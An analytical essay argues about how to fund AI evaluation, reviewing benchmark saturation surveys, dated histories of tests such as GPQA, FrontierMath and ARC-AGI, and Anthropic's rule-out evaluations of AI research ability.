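# Short-lived AI evaluations and the case for funding lasting measurement methods

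## The argument for funding methods over single-use tests

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they might cause. The companies that build the systems run these tests, as do universities, non-profit groups and governments. Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use them to compare systems. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) traces benchmarks back to a research practice of the 1980s. They are appealing because every system takes the same test and anyone can follow the scores over time. According to the same survey, however, a score holds only for the kind of question on the test, and developers who run one test repeatedly may end up tuning their systems to it.

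A benchmark can also become too easy. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that many frontier models (the most capable available at a given date) have since clustered in the high 80s. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the best models score so near the ceiling that the test can no longer distinguish them.

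An applied evaluation has a narrower purpose, which is to inform one decision, often whether to release a model and under what safeguards. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can carry out a cyber-attack from start to finish on its own. Testers build a mock corporate network, give the model an attacker's tools and record how far it gets. The company owes the safeguards if the model takes over the network, but has grounds to release it as planned if it stalls halfway. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also runs attack simulations, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of them from end to end. Once models can do that, the next model will probably complete the simulation as well, so running it no longer provides any reassurance.

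A score depends on the testers as well as the model. The software around a model during a test, called the harness, gives it tools, manages its memory and submits its answers. UK AISI's open-source framework, for instance, handles prompts, tool use, multi-turn conversations and grading by a model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance or, when testers are looking for harm, its worst behaviour.

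Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, explains why elicitation matters with an imaginary cooking assistant that is asked how to get french fries out of a deep fryer and how to get a cake out of an oven. With an ordinary prompt, the assistant recommends a utensil and gloves. If the tester adds that the kitchen has no utensils, it may recommend using fingers for the fries, which makes half of its answers dangerous. If there are no gloves either, both answers are dangerous. The measured risk rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 although the model hasn't changed. If r(p) is the share of dangerous answers under prompt p, the worst case is the largest r(p) over all possible prompts. Testers know only the largest value among the prompts they have tried, which is a lower bound on the worst case.

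### Three premises and a conclusion about money

A generation is a group of models that come out at about the same time and have similar training and abilities. Generations follow each other quickly. A method transfers if it still gives correct results on models newer than those its designers had.

1. Applied evaluations lose their use within months.
2. Validity theory (the study of whether a test measures what its users think it measures), elicitation and statistical methods transfer to later models.
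3. Money spent on what lasts returns more than money spent on what expires.

Therefore methods deserve a larger share of evaluation funding.

Premise 1 would fail if evaluations built for one decision also informed similar decisions a year or two later. Saturated benchmarks are weaker evidence for the premise than they seem, because benchmarks are meant to rank models and can't do so once the models' scores cluster together. An applied evaluation only has to show whether a model falls above or below a threshold, and it can keep doing that for smaller and cheaper models long after frontier models have passed the threshold.

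A method that worked on one generation of models but misled its users on the next would be strong evidence against premise 2. For example, a prompting technique might no longer draw out a model's best work, or difficulty ratings from old models might put new models in the wrong order. A reader's reply to the LessWrong post *We need a science of evals* suggests the right standard when it calls prediction the guiding light of science. Researchers can freeze a method, wait for new models, apply it unchanged and compare its predictions with what the models do.

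Premise 3 depends on the return on evaluation work, which is roughly its value per month, times the months it stays in use, divided by its cost. Durability increases only the months of use. A test that expires after six months gives a better return than an equally expensive method that lasts five years if the test is more than ten times as valuable per month. A test that stops one dangerous release might well be that valuable. A method also has no value until somebody builds or runs a test with it. Records showing that short-lived tests changed important decisions while methods papers changed nobody's practice would refute the premise.

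### What its supporters have claimed

The best-known early appeal for funding evaluation methods is *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It starts from the worry that test results are not yet reliable enough to justify a costly decision, such as holding back a product and then defending that choice in court. It does not discuss tests expiring. It has good evidence that results are fragile. One study it cites found that subtle changes in prompt formatting produced accuracy differences of up to 76 points, and Anthropic reported shifts of about five points from changes as small as replacing round brackets with square ones. The paper proposes that evaluation mature as aviation did, from pioneers who hoped to get planes off the ground to standards backed by statistics and law. Apollo Research asked public bodies such as the National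 Science Foundation for grants and AI companies for research money.

Apollo Research writes in the post that a mature field should be able to answer whether evaluations of today's systems predict anything about future ones. It therefore treats something close to premise 2 as a goal, and some of its evidence points against the premise. Google's Gemini Ultra took the record on MMLU with a new prompting technique, but under another technique (sample 32 answers, take the majority) GPT-4 still came out ahead. Days later Microsoft published a third technique and narrowly took the record. This suggests that elicitation techniques may not last, but it shows only that somebody soon found a better one, and leaves open whether the old ones would fail on newer models. Apollo Research (2024) complained in November of that year that good evaluations were too few as well as too weak, and asked for more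 resources for the science, development and running of tests together, without proposing to move money from tests to methods.

Weidinger, Raji and eight other researchers from Google DeepMind, Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere come closest to making the full argument in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025). They contrast sciences, which refine their instruments over time, with the habit of producing static benchmarks that their makers expect to be obsolete within a few months. They give no source for the few months. They use the history of other fields to support the claim that measurement accumulates. Early thermometers gave conflicting readings, from which engineers learned to look for a reliable liquid, and physicists learned something about temperature itself through further calibration.

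The comparison with the thermometer makes the case for funding methods look stronger than it is, because temperature stayed the same while people got better at measuring it, and AI models change. Car safety, another example in the paper, fits better. Cars changed, and so did the idea of a safe car, which in Europe grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The lasting part was a body of people with the authority to keep revising the test. Weidinger and colleagues ask for such institutions, along with measures that reflect real-world use, so their history supports paying for permanent testers at least as well as it supports paying for methods. They also report that running HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for the open ones. Better methods might make testing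 less expensive, but some of the expense recurs with every generation of models.

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, makes the US government's own case for measurement science. They wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates advanced models. The post appeared no later than 27 January 2026, when Quality Digest (2026) reprinted it. Most of it lists open questions, including whether a benchmark of maths problems measures mathematical reasoning or only accuracy on those problems, and how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. It also asks how evaluators should report uncertainty and what human baseline they should compare scores against. CAISI is therefore hardly claiming that the answers already exist and transfer,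 and it does not say that tests expire. Its only relevant assertion is that its cybersecurity and biosecurity evaluations rely on continuing research into methods. If that is right, tests and methods are complements, and a funder who neglects one wastes money on the other.

Premise 3 has prominent backers but little evidence. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, argues in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that technology for governance, including measurement, is the most leveraged thing people with strong technical skills can now work on, because governments cannot regulate what they cannot measure. He draws on climate policy, where better measurement and falling costs improved outcomes. Clark endorsed the essay in *Import AI 446* (February 2026). He has spent his career on AI measurement and built teams for it at Anthropic, so he is well informed but also an interested party. Specialists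 who answered *Expert Survey* (2025) consistently rated evaluation methodology highly for importance and tractability. These sources favour measurement in general, but none compares a dollar spent on a method with a dollar spent on a test, and the funder Open Philanthropy named both inadequate benchmarks and the immature science of evaluation as problems to solve.

### The same decay, a different use of the money

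People who accept premise 1 can reject the conclusion. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, argue that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, test questions leak into training data, and developers optimise for whatever the tests reward. One of their examples is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles meant to resist memorisation. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored roughly 85 percent on it by February 2026, nine months after the paper introducing the puzzles. They conclude that funders should replace one-time grants with sustained support for a permanent capacity to evaluate, with new questions every month, tests that a program generates on the spot, and secret question sets under strict access controls. Research into what tests measure is one of their four priorities.

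Sarma and colleagues' evidence covers only public benchmarks, with no data on how long applied evaluations stay useful. Two years is also much longer than the months in premise 1. Language models drafted most of the paper's text under human direction and fact-checking, so careful readers will want to check the studies it cites. The paper also says that benchmarks degrade faster than anyone can replace them, which is a problem for a plan that depends on replacing them.

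Still, the logic is sound, and others share it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund the production and upkeep of frontier benchmarks as a public good, on a scale that matches the pace of model improvement. In a study of evaluation in Africa, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that project grants can pay for a good single evaluation but cannot sustain a permanent team with its own computing power and a multi-year mandate. If tests wear out quickly and decisions still depend on them, a funder has to buy more of them. Premise 1 alone therefore supports spending more on tests, and the case for funding methods instead depends on premises 2 and 3. Monitoring after release also competes for the money, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that it gets far less money and attention than testing before release.

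### Principles, procedures and calibrated instruments

Premise 2 is hard to test as stated because "methods" covers at least three kinds of thing, each of which might last for a different reason.

A principle is a general rule about testing that doesn't depend on any particular model. For example, machine-learning students learn in their first year never to train a system on the data they will test it with. Another principle is that an elicited result is only a lower bound, and Gal adds that testers should always assume someone is trying to beat the test. Rules like these will hold for any future model, which supports premise 2. But they weaken the funding argument because they cost almost nothing, since everyone in the field can already read them. Some principles also set limits that money cannot remove. A reply to Apollo Research's November post, *Development and interpretation of evals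 is complicated*, argues that black-box evaluations, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs, are fundamentally limited in the claims they can support.

A procedure is a sequence of steps that testers can repeat. To estimate the harm a malicious user could do, for example, testers try many prompts on a practice set of questions, pick the prompt that does the most damage and then report its result on questions they have held back. A procedure can fail while the principle behind it still holds. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen cars detected the laboratory emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode during it. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The laboratory procedure had failed, but its failure strengthened the case for the principle that testers should expect an adversary. Gal saw a milder example when he helped to run a competition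 in marking brain tumours on scans. Entrants found loopholes in the scoring, and the organisers had to improve it for the following year. A practitioner's blog post, hamel.dev's *Will today’s evaluation methods still be relevant in 5-10 years* (2025), similarly predicts that systematic error analysis will endure and that today's prompting tricks might not, but it gives no data for either prediction.

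A calibrated instrument is a procedure with numbers already fixed from past measurements, like the marks on a thermometer. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes something similar for AI, with scales of general ability in place of scores tied to one set of tasks. Another approach is item response theory, a family of statistical models that place the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. An instrument that stayed accurate would be the best case for premise 2, because testers could measure a new model's ability on an existing scale and predict how it would do on tasks it had not been given. It is also the easiest of the three to ruin. When the numbers come from the answers of particular models, a new generation that finds the old hard questions easy and some of the old easy ones hard will get a wrong reading,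 and testers won't be able to see the error from the scale itself.

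## Surveys and dated histories of benchmarks

Premise 1, that applied evaluations lose their use within months, is easiest to check on benchmarks, because companies publish dated benchmark scores. Writers on the subject often treat the answer as common knowledge. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) claims that benchmarks once drove progress for years and now last months, but gives no data. The host of a podcast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds and runs benchmarks, similarly estimated that most tests last months and the really good ones last a year or two.

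### How to measure saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 60 text benchmarks. They first collected 190 benchmarks from 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five of these sources and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a leaderboard with reasonably recent results. They added two more from a search of highly cited papers and used further searches to fill gaps, for example in multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, origin and top five scores.

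Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In stagnation, the best models are statistically indistinguishable but still score well below the ceiling, so a better kind of model may raise scores again.

Their index measures how tightly the top five scores cluster. Suppose a test has n questions and a model answers a share s of them correctly. The usual standard error of that score, which is roughly how far it would move if the model faced n different questions of the same kind, is √(s(1 − s)/n). The benchmarks in the survey range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would have almost no error under this formula. Akhtar and colleagues therefore replace n with a smaller effective size m, which by default is the square root of n. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error:

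R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

The saturation index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The survey labels an index of at least 0.7 "high" and one of at least 0.9 "very high", and counts both as saturated. Lower values are "moderate" (0.3 to 0.7), "low" (0.01 to 0.3) or "very low" (below 0.01).

On a 400-question test, the best model might score 90 percent and the fifth-best 86. With an effective size of 20, the standard error of the gap is √(0.09/20 + 0.1204/20), or about 10 points. R, the 4-point gap divided by its standard error, is then 0.39, and the index is about 0.86, which is high. If the formula uses all 400 questions with the same scores, the standard error falls to 2.3 points, R rises to 1.74 and the index drops to about 0.05, which is low.

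When Akhtar and colleagues ran this comparison on their own data, using the full test size left the benchmarks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3 percent) stayed in the same band. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3 percent did. They conclude that the order is stable and that most benchmarks move only to a neighbouring band. The index is therefore a reasonable way to judge which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but it is much less reliable for counting how many are saturated, and the paper's headline finding is such a count.

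The cut-off of 0.7 is also unusual. It corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 of the paper's enlarged standard errors, or about 2.7 ordinary standard errors on a 400-question test. Statisticians normally accept a gap of more than 1.96 ordinary standard errors as a real difference. On any test with more than about 120 questions, the index can therefore rate two models as indistinguishable when a conventional significance test would separate them. Comparisons between the models are also more precise than the formula implies, because all the models answer the same questions.

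Still, there is a case for a generous margin of error, because the choice of questions is not the only source of noise. Epoch AI found that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, moved between 74 and 80 percent with the configuration of the test, as The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported. The top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' data span only 4.8 points on that benchmark, from 87.7 to 82.9 percent, so their order might depend entirely on how somebody ran the test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which gives an index of about 0.88 with the default formula and 0.16 with the full test size. Here the default is closer to the truth. (One of the paper's tables lists 564 questions, but the default index would be high on that figure too.)

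### What the survey found

By the default index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated, 14 of them very highly. The saturated share is 42.9 percent among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5 percent among those more than 60 months old. The average index rises only from 0.51 to 0.60 between these groups, and Akhtar and colleagues report that the trend is not statistically significant. Age stands out in a regression that includes many benchmark properties. However, that regression accounts for 88 percent of the variation in the index, a suspiciously close fit for 60 benchmarks and at least nine properties, so the raw comparison is safer to rely on.

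The most important finding for premise 1 is that 42.9 percent of the recent, widely used tests had stopped clearly separating the top models in under two years. That is fast enough to worry anyone paying for such tests. But more than half of the recent tests still separated the top models clearly, as did 45 percent of the tests more than five years old.

Larger tests had lower saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues sensibly advise designers to write more questions. But the formula itself produces part of this association, because adding questions shrinks the standard error, which lowers the index. If the 400-question test above had 6,400 questions and the models scored the same, its index would fall from 0.86 to 0.54, or from high to moderate. The survey cannot show how much of the association has other causes.

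Expert authorship is the other property that seemed to help. Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than others of comparable age, which the paper's abstract presents as a main result. This result deserves caution because the crowdsourced benchmarks are considerably older on average. Human experts also produced the two benchmarks that the paper uses to illustrate its data, GPQA Diamond and the maths test Math-500, and both have a high saturation index.

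The claim that secrecy does not help is weaker still. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public tests and private ones, which keep their questions secret, and they reject the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Since 31 of the 60 were unsaturated, four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6 percent of the time. The survey could therefore hardly have detected a benefit even if all four private tests had been unsaturated, and private test sets may well prolong a benchmark's life.

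Several other supposed safeguards made no visible difference, and these comparisons used larger groups. The 31 benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as the 28 that offer fixed choices. Tests in several languages looked more durable than English-only tests, but they were also younger, averaging 32.9 months against 48.9. Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults, such as leaked questions or wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. These 40 were more saturated than the rest, but also older.

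### Why a snapshot does not give a lifespan

Akhtar and colleagues recorded when each benchmark came out and how close together the top scores on its leaderboard were when they looked, but not when those scores became close. A saturated benchmark that is six years old may therefore have lasted one year or five before saturating.

Comparing the age groups would give a reliable estimate of lifespan only if benchmarks from different years aged at the same speed. A benchmark from 2018 was used on weak language models in its first years, whereas one from 2024 was used on strong models immediately. The saturation rates of 43 percent for young benchmarks and 55 percent for old ones therefore don't establish that half of all benchmarks saturate by some age between two and five years. Saturation can also reverse, because the gap between first and fifth place widens when one model pulls ahead of the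 rest.

The way benchmarks were selected for the sample also matters, because omitting abandoned tests makes benchmarks look more durable than they are. A test that companies dropped after three reports because every model had mastered it could not qualify. Other surveys have left out the same kind of evidence. The team behind Stanford's annual AI Index examined about 50 benchmarks for the 2023 edition and found minimal progress on most of them. The team left some out of the report for that reason, as Vanessa Parli explained in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023).

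There is also a bias in the other direction, because companies have the most reason to train for the benchmarks they report most often. This effect looks small within the sample, since neither citations nor appearances in technical reports were significantly associated with saturation once Akhtar and colleagues accounted for age. But every benchmark drawn from company reports was already popular, so the comparison provides little evidence about obscure ones.

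The survey also counts stagnation as saturation. Its index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it does not measure how much room remains above that score. LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79 percent. Math-500 has a lower index, 0.92, although its top five models score between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that LiveBench has probably stagnated, and that stagnation and saturation are often hard to separate in practice.

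The difference matters to a funder because somebody has to replace a saturated test, while a stagnated one may become useful again at no cost when better models arrive. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides on the survey, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, as an example. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5 percent on these puzzles. This history also weakens the survey's case for expert authorship, since the survey names ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that has stayed unsaturated.

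Scores can also stall because the test is faulty, as happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which rejected some correct solutions. The remedy in that case is to repair the test rather than wait for better models or write harder questions.

### An earlier survey and its flat curves

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) includes a record of scores over time, which the later survey lacks. Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a public repository of AI results, covering 2008 to mid-2021. They traced how the record score on each benchmark rose and sorted the curves by shape. Of 1,079 curves, 460 rose continuously, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

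Of the 619 curves that went flat at some stage, 241, or nearly four in ten, later rose sharply again, and others may have done so after the data ended. A benchmark whose curve has flattened may therefore not be dead. Ott and colleagues point out that a curve can flatten because the technology has stalled, because researchers have lost interest or because the test has no room left for improvement, and the shape alone can't show which.

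A survey can also describe a benchmark as still growing when progress on it has nearly stopped. One survey chose ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, as its example of continuous growth. By April 2023 Stanford HAI was using it to illustrate saturation, because the best system had reached 91 percent in 2021 and the record had improved by only 0.1 points in 2022.

Ott and colleagues conclude that a large share of benchmarks quickly approached saturation and that the effect was strongest in recent years. Their data can't show how many did so within months, because they classified only curves with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. A benchmark that models mastered in eight months would be missing from the analysis. The repository's coverage was also patchy. They read a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 of the benchmarks, found 14 with new record scores,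 and estimated from these that the repository held about a third of all records, though an estimate based on 14 papers is rough.

Ott and colleagues' most useful finding for the funding argument may be that many benchmarks were neglected. Only 51 percent of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets that first appeared in 2018, the most popular 22 percent featured in as many papers as all the rest together. The researchers say that gaps in the repository exaggerate the neglect, but many benchmarks evidently went out of use because hardly anyone had adopted them, which more durable questions would not have prevented.

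### Histories with dates

Individual benchmarks have clearer histories, though each has some peculiarity that affects how to read it.

GPQA is the best-documented case of a hard test that lasted. Its makers paid experts to write questions in their own fields, and experts from other fields tried to answer them to confirm that they required specialist knowledge. GPT-4 scored 38.8 percent on the Diamond set when GPQA appeared in November 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, judges that GPQA only really saturated in the winter of 2025, about two years later. Some maths benchmarks saturated as soon as OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but GPQA did not. The saturation date is one specialist's judgement, and another definition would give a different date. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*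 calls a benchmark dead if the top model scores 80 percent at launch, and by that rule a new test with GPQA's late-2025 scores would not have been worth releasing.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original and very difficult maths problems. When it came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 percent. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48, or 31 percent, up from a previous best of 19 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier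 saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

These scores come from two versions of the problem set. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. A wrong answer key marks correct solutions as failures, so the correction may explain part of the jump from 31 to 88 percent. It can't explain the sixfold rise on the original problems between July 2025 and January 2026, or the rise from 88 to 97.6 percent on the corrected ones. Without the correction, scores might have stopped rising below 100 percent, and observers could have mistaken the errors for a limit on what models can do.

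The June results also show that a small test can fail to distinguish models reliably even when the leading model still has room to improve. The 13-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 amounts to five or six of the 43 problems. By the ordinary formula, that is about 1.6 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Epoch AI had a harder maths test ready almost at once. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and four other systems scored zero. The low scores may not last. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, published in October 2026, reports that an internal OpenAI model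 has solved several hundred open problems. Such announcements leave out the failures, so readers can't tell from them what share of a fixed list the model would solve, which is the figure Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark to supply.

The ARC-AGI puzzles have had three versions, and models have improved faster on the later ones. Sarma and colleagues noted that models came close to mastering the second version within a year. The third puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent at the release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on its standard harness and 99.9 percent on a harness with features that OpenAI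 designed.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, shows that models can master benchmark tasks before anyone outside the project has seen them. A model receives the documentation of an existing program and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves identically. The designers can raise the difficulty by choosing larger programs, which range from a few dozen lines to a hundred thousand or more. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led the work, said on the Epoch AI podcast that models had already mastered many of the tasks from the project's early phase. They could rebuild a text converter with about 16,000 lines of code, a job that he very roughly guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. They still could not do the hardest tasks, although he suspected that a larger computing budget might be enough.

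The table lists the dates as of early October 2026. For comparison, it includes the older grade-school maths exam that Mint describes.

| Test | Starting point | Later result | Time between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, first version | 2019 | 97.5% in July 2026 | At most about 7 years | ARC Prize Foundation |
| OpenAI's grade-school maths exam | About 2021, 55% | Passed easily in 2023 | About 2 years | Mint |
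| GPQA | November 2023, 38.8% (Diamond set) | Saturated in winter 2025, in Epoch AI's judgement | About 2 years | Akhtar and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Introductory paper, 2025 | About 85% in February 2026 | 9 months | Sarma and colleagues |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025, about 5% of 50 problems | 97.6% of 43 corrected problems in September 2026 | 14 months | 量子位 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, 0.5% | 62.7% in September 2026 on the standard harness | 6 months, with room left | ARC Prize Foundation |
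| MirrorCode, early tasks | Still in development | Many solved before release | None | Epoch AI |

Starting with very low scores did not make these tests last long. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that models score between 0.1 and 10 percent on a new benchmark at first. It also repeats advice from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. GPQA started at almost 39 percent and lasted about two years. Tier 4 started at 5 percent and lasted 14 months, and ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.5 percent and passed 60 percent within six months. Models were improving faster by the time the later tests came out, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the advice. But a low score shows only that models can't do a task yet, not how soon they will learn to.

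### How long benchmarks last

The documented useful lives of benchmarks range from zero, for some MirrorCode tasks, to more than a decade for ImageNet, which dates from 2009. Among hard tests released since late 2023, most documented cases lasted between nine months and two years. Older benchmarks lasted multiple years, so the decline supports the general direction of premise 1. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that most benchmarks last only months, because nobody has dated the saturation of a representative sample.

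Famous cases probably make benchmarks look shorter-lived than they are, because tests that saturate quickly get more attention than tests that keep working. GPQA, ARC-AGI-2 and Tier 4 all came close to their ceilings within about two years, but in the survey by Akhtar and colleagues, only 42.9 percent of benchmarks under two years old were saturated. By this rough comparison, the famous cases could overstate the rate of saturation by a factor of about two. The true factor may be smaller, because the scores the survey reports come mostly from 2025 models, and frontier models have improved a great deal since then. Famous cases can also make benchmarks look longer-lived than they are. GPQA was unusually expensive and carefully made, and cheaper tests from the same period may have saturated sooner without anyone recording it.

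Replacing tests at this pace costs money, and some benchmarks now cost millions of dollars to build, according to the podcast's host. Burnham advises releasing a few sample tasks early, before spending six months on the rest, and abandoning the project if models solve them. Adamczewski estimates, without much confidence, that AI tools make him about twice as fast at building benchmarks, which would partly offset how much faster they become obsolete. Burnham also thinks a benchmark is worth having even if models master it by the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

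## Evaluations and trials built for particular decisions

Premise 1 is about applied evaluations, most of which the benchmark surveys leave out. Such a test can become obsolete in three ways. Every new model may pass it. A newer model may replace the one tested, so the result is still sound but describes a product few people still use. Or the test may no longer affect the decision it was built for, because a company has redefined its threshold or has already taken the precaution that the test could have triggered. Which of these has happened matters to funders, because a different part of the work stays usable in each case.

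Anthropic has published a long and detailed record of such tests. With each major model, it releases a system card that describes the tests it ran and gives the reasons for its release decision.

### Anthropic's tests of AI research ability

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to extra safeguards once a model crosses certain thresholds. One threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that crosses this threshold needs strong protection against theft, and the company must explain in writing how it keeps the risk from a model with harmful goals of its own acceptably low.

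It is hard to test whether a model could do a researcher's whole job, so Anthropic used shorter tasks, which it calls rule-out evaluations. If a model fails at tasks that an entry-level researcher can do, it can't replace the researcher. Passing removes that reassurance but doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold of being able to do the whole job.

Anthropic had two sets of these tasks in use by May 2025, when it released Claude 4. The six tasks in the first set were to speed up a kernel (a piece of low-level code), forecast a time series, train a small language model faster, teach a four-legged robot to move, write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, and build software that helped a weaker model do better at a text-based task. The second set used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on.

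In May 2025 these tests gave clear results. According to the online summary *Primers • Claude 4*, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 on the second suite, against a threshold of 0.6, and its best kernel ran 73 times faster than the original. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored higher on the second suite, at 0.440, but this hardly matters for a rule-out test, since both models were well below the threshold.

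By November, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604 on the second suite and made the kernel 252 times faster. Within six months of the Claude 4 release, therefore, the tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated autonomy tests and that they no longer provided useful evidence.

Some of the tests lasted longer. The table gives a score on each side of the threshold where there is one. The scores come from Anthropic's system cards, except the May 2025 scores, which come from the summary.

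| Test | Threshold | Short of the threshold | Past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second research suite | 0.6 | 0.355 (May 2025) | 0.604 (November 2025) |
| Kernel task | 100 times faster | 73 times (May 2025) | 252 times (November 2025) |
| Time series, hard version | Error below 5.3 | 5.8 (February 2026) | 4.55 (April 2026) |
| Compiler, complex tests | 90% | 77.2% (April 2026) | None |
| Hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 50% | 47% (February 2026) | None |

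In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that the model exceeds top human performance on all these research tasks. Its own results contradict this for the compiler task, where the model scored 13 points below the 90 percent mark that Anthropic estimated would take a human expert about 40 hours to reach. A shorter suite built around the hardest tasks might have stayed useful as a rule-out test for longer.

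The exhausted tests were still useful for a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out less than two weeks after Opus 4.6 and crossed most of the same thresholds. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 performed at or below the level of Opus 4.6 on the automated tests, so Anthropic released it under the same safeguards. Even when a test can't show that a model is safe, it can show that the model is no more capable than one already on the market. That supports using the same safeguards, as long as the company made the right decision about the earlier model.

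### Whether open-ended scores still separated models

Several of the research tasks have no maximum score. Code can always run faster, in principle, so a task scored on speed should keep separating models after they pass the threshold. In April, Anthropic stopped reporting the tasks scored between 0 and 1 because they no longer distinguished recent generations of models. It kept the open-ended ones for comparison, which lets readers check how well they worked.

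The evaluations could detect large improvements. Mythos Preview beat both predecessors on all six measures that Anthropic reported. It trained a small language model 52 times faster than the starting code, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6 and about 17 times for Opus 4.5. Its best score on the robot task was 30.9, compared with 21.0 and 19.5 for its predecessors.

The results were poor for smaller improvements. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 on only three of the six measures. It did considerably worse on the kernel task, with a best speed-up of 190 times compared with 252 for Opus 4.5, although Anthropic's general testing found Opus 4.6 to be an upgrade in almost all respects. Part of the reason may be that the kernel figure is the best of many attempts, so one lucky run can decide it.

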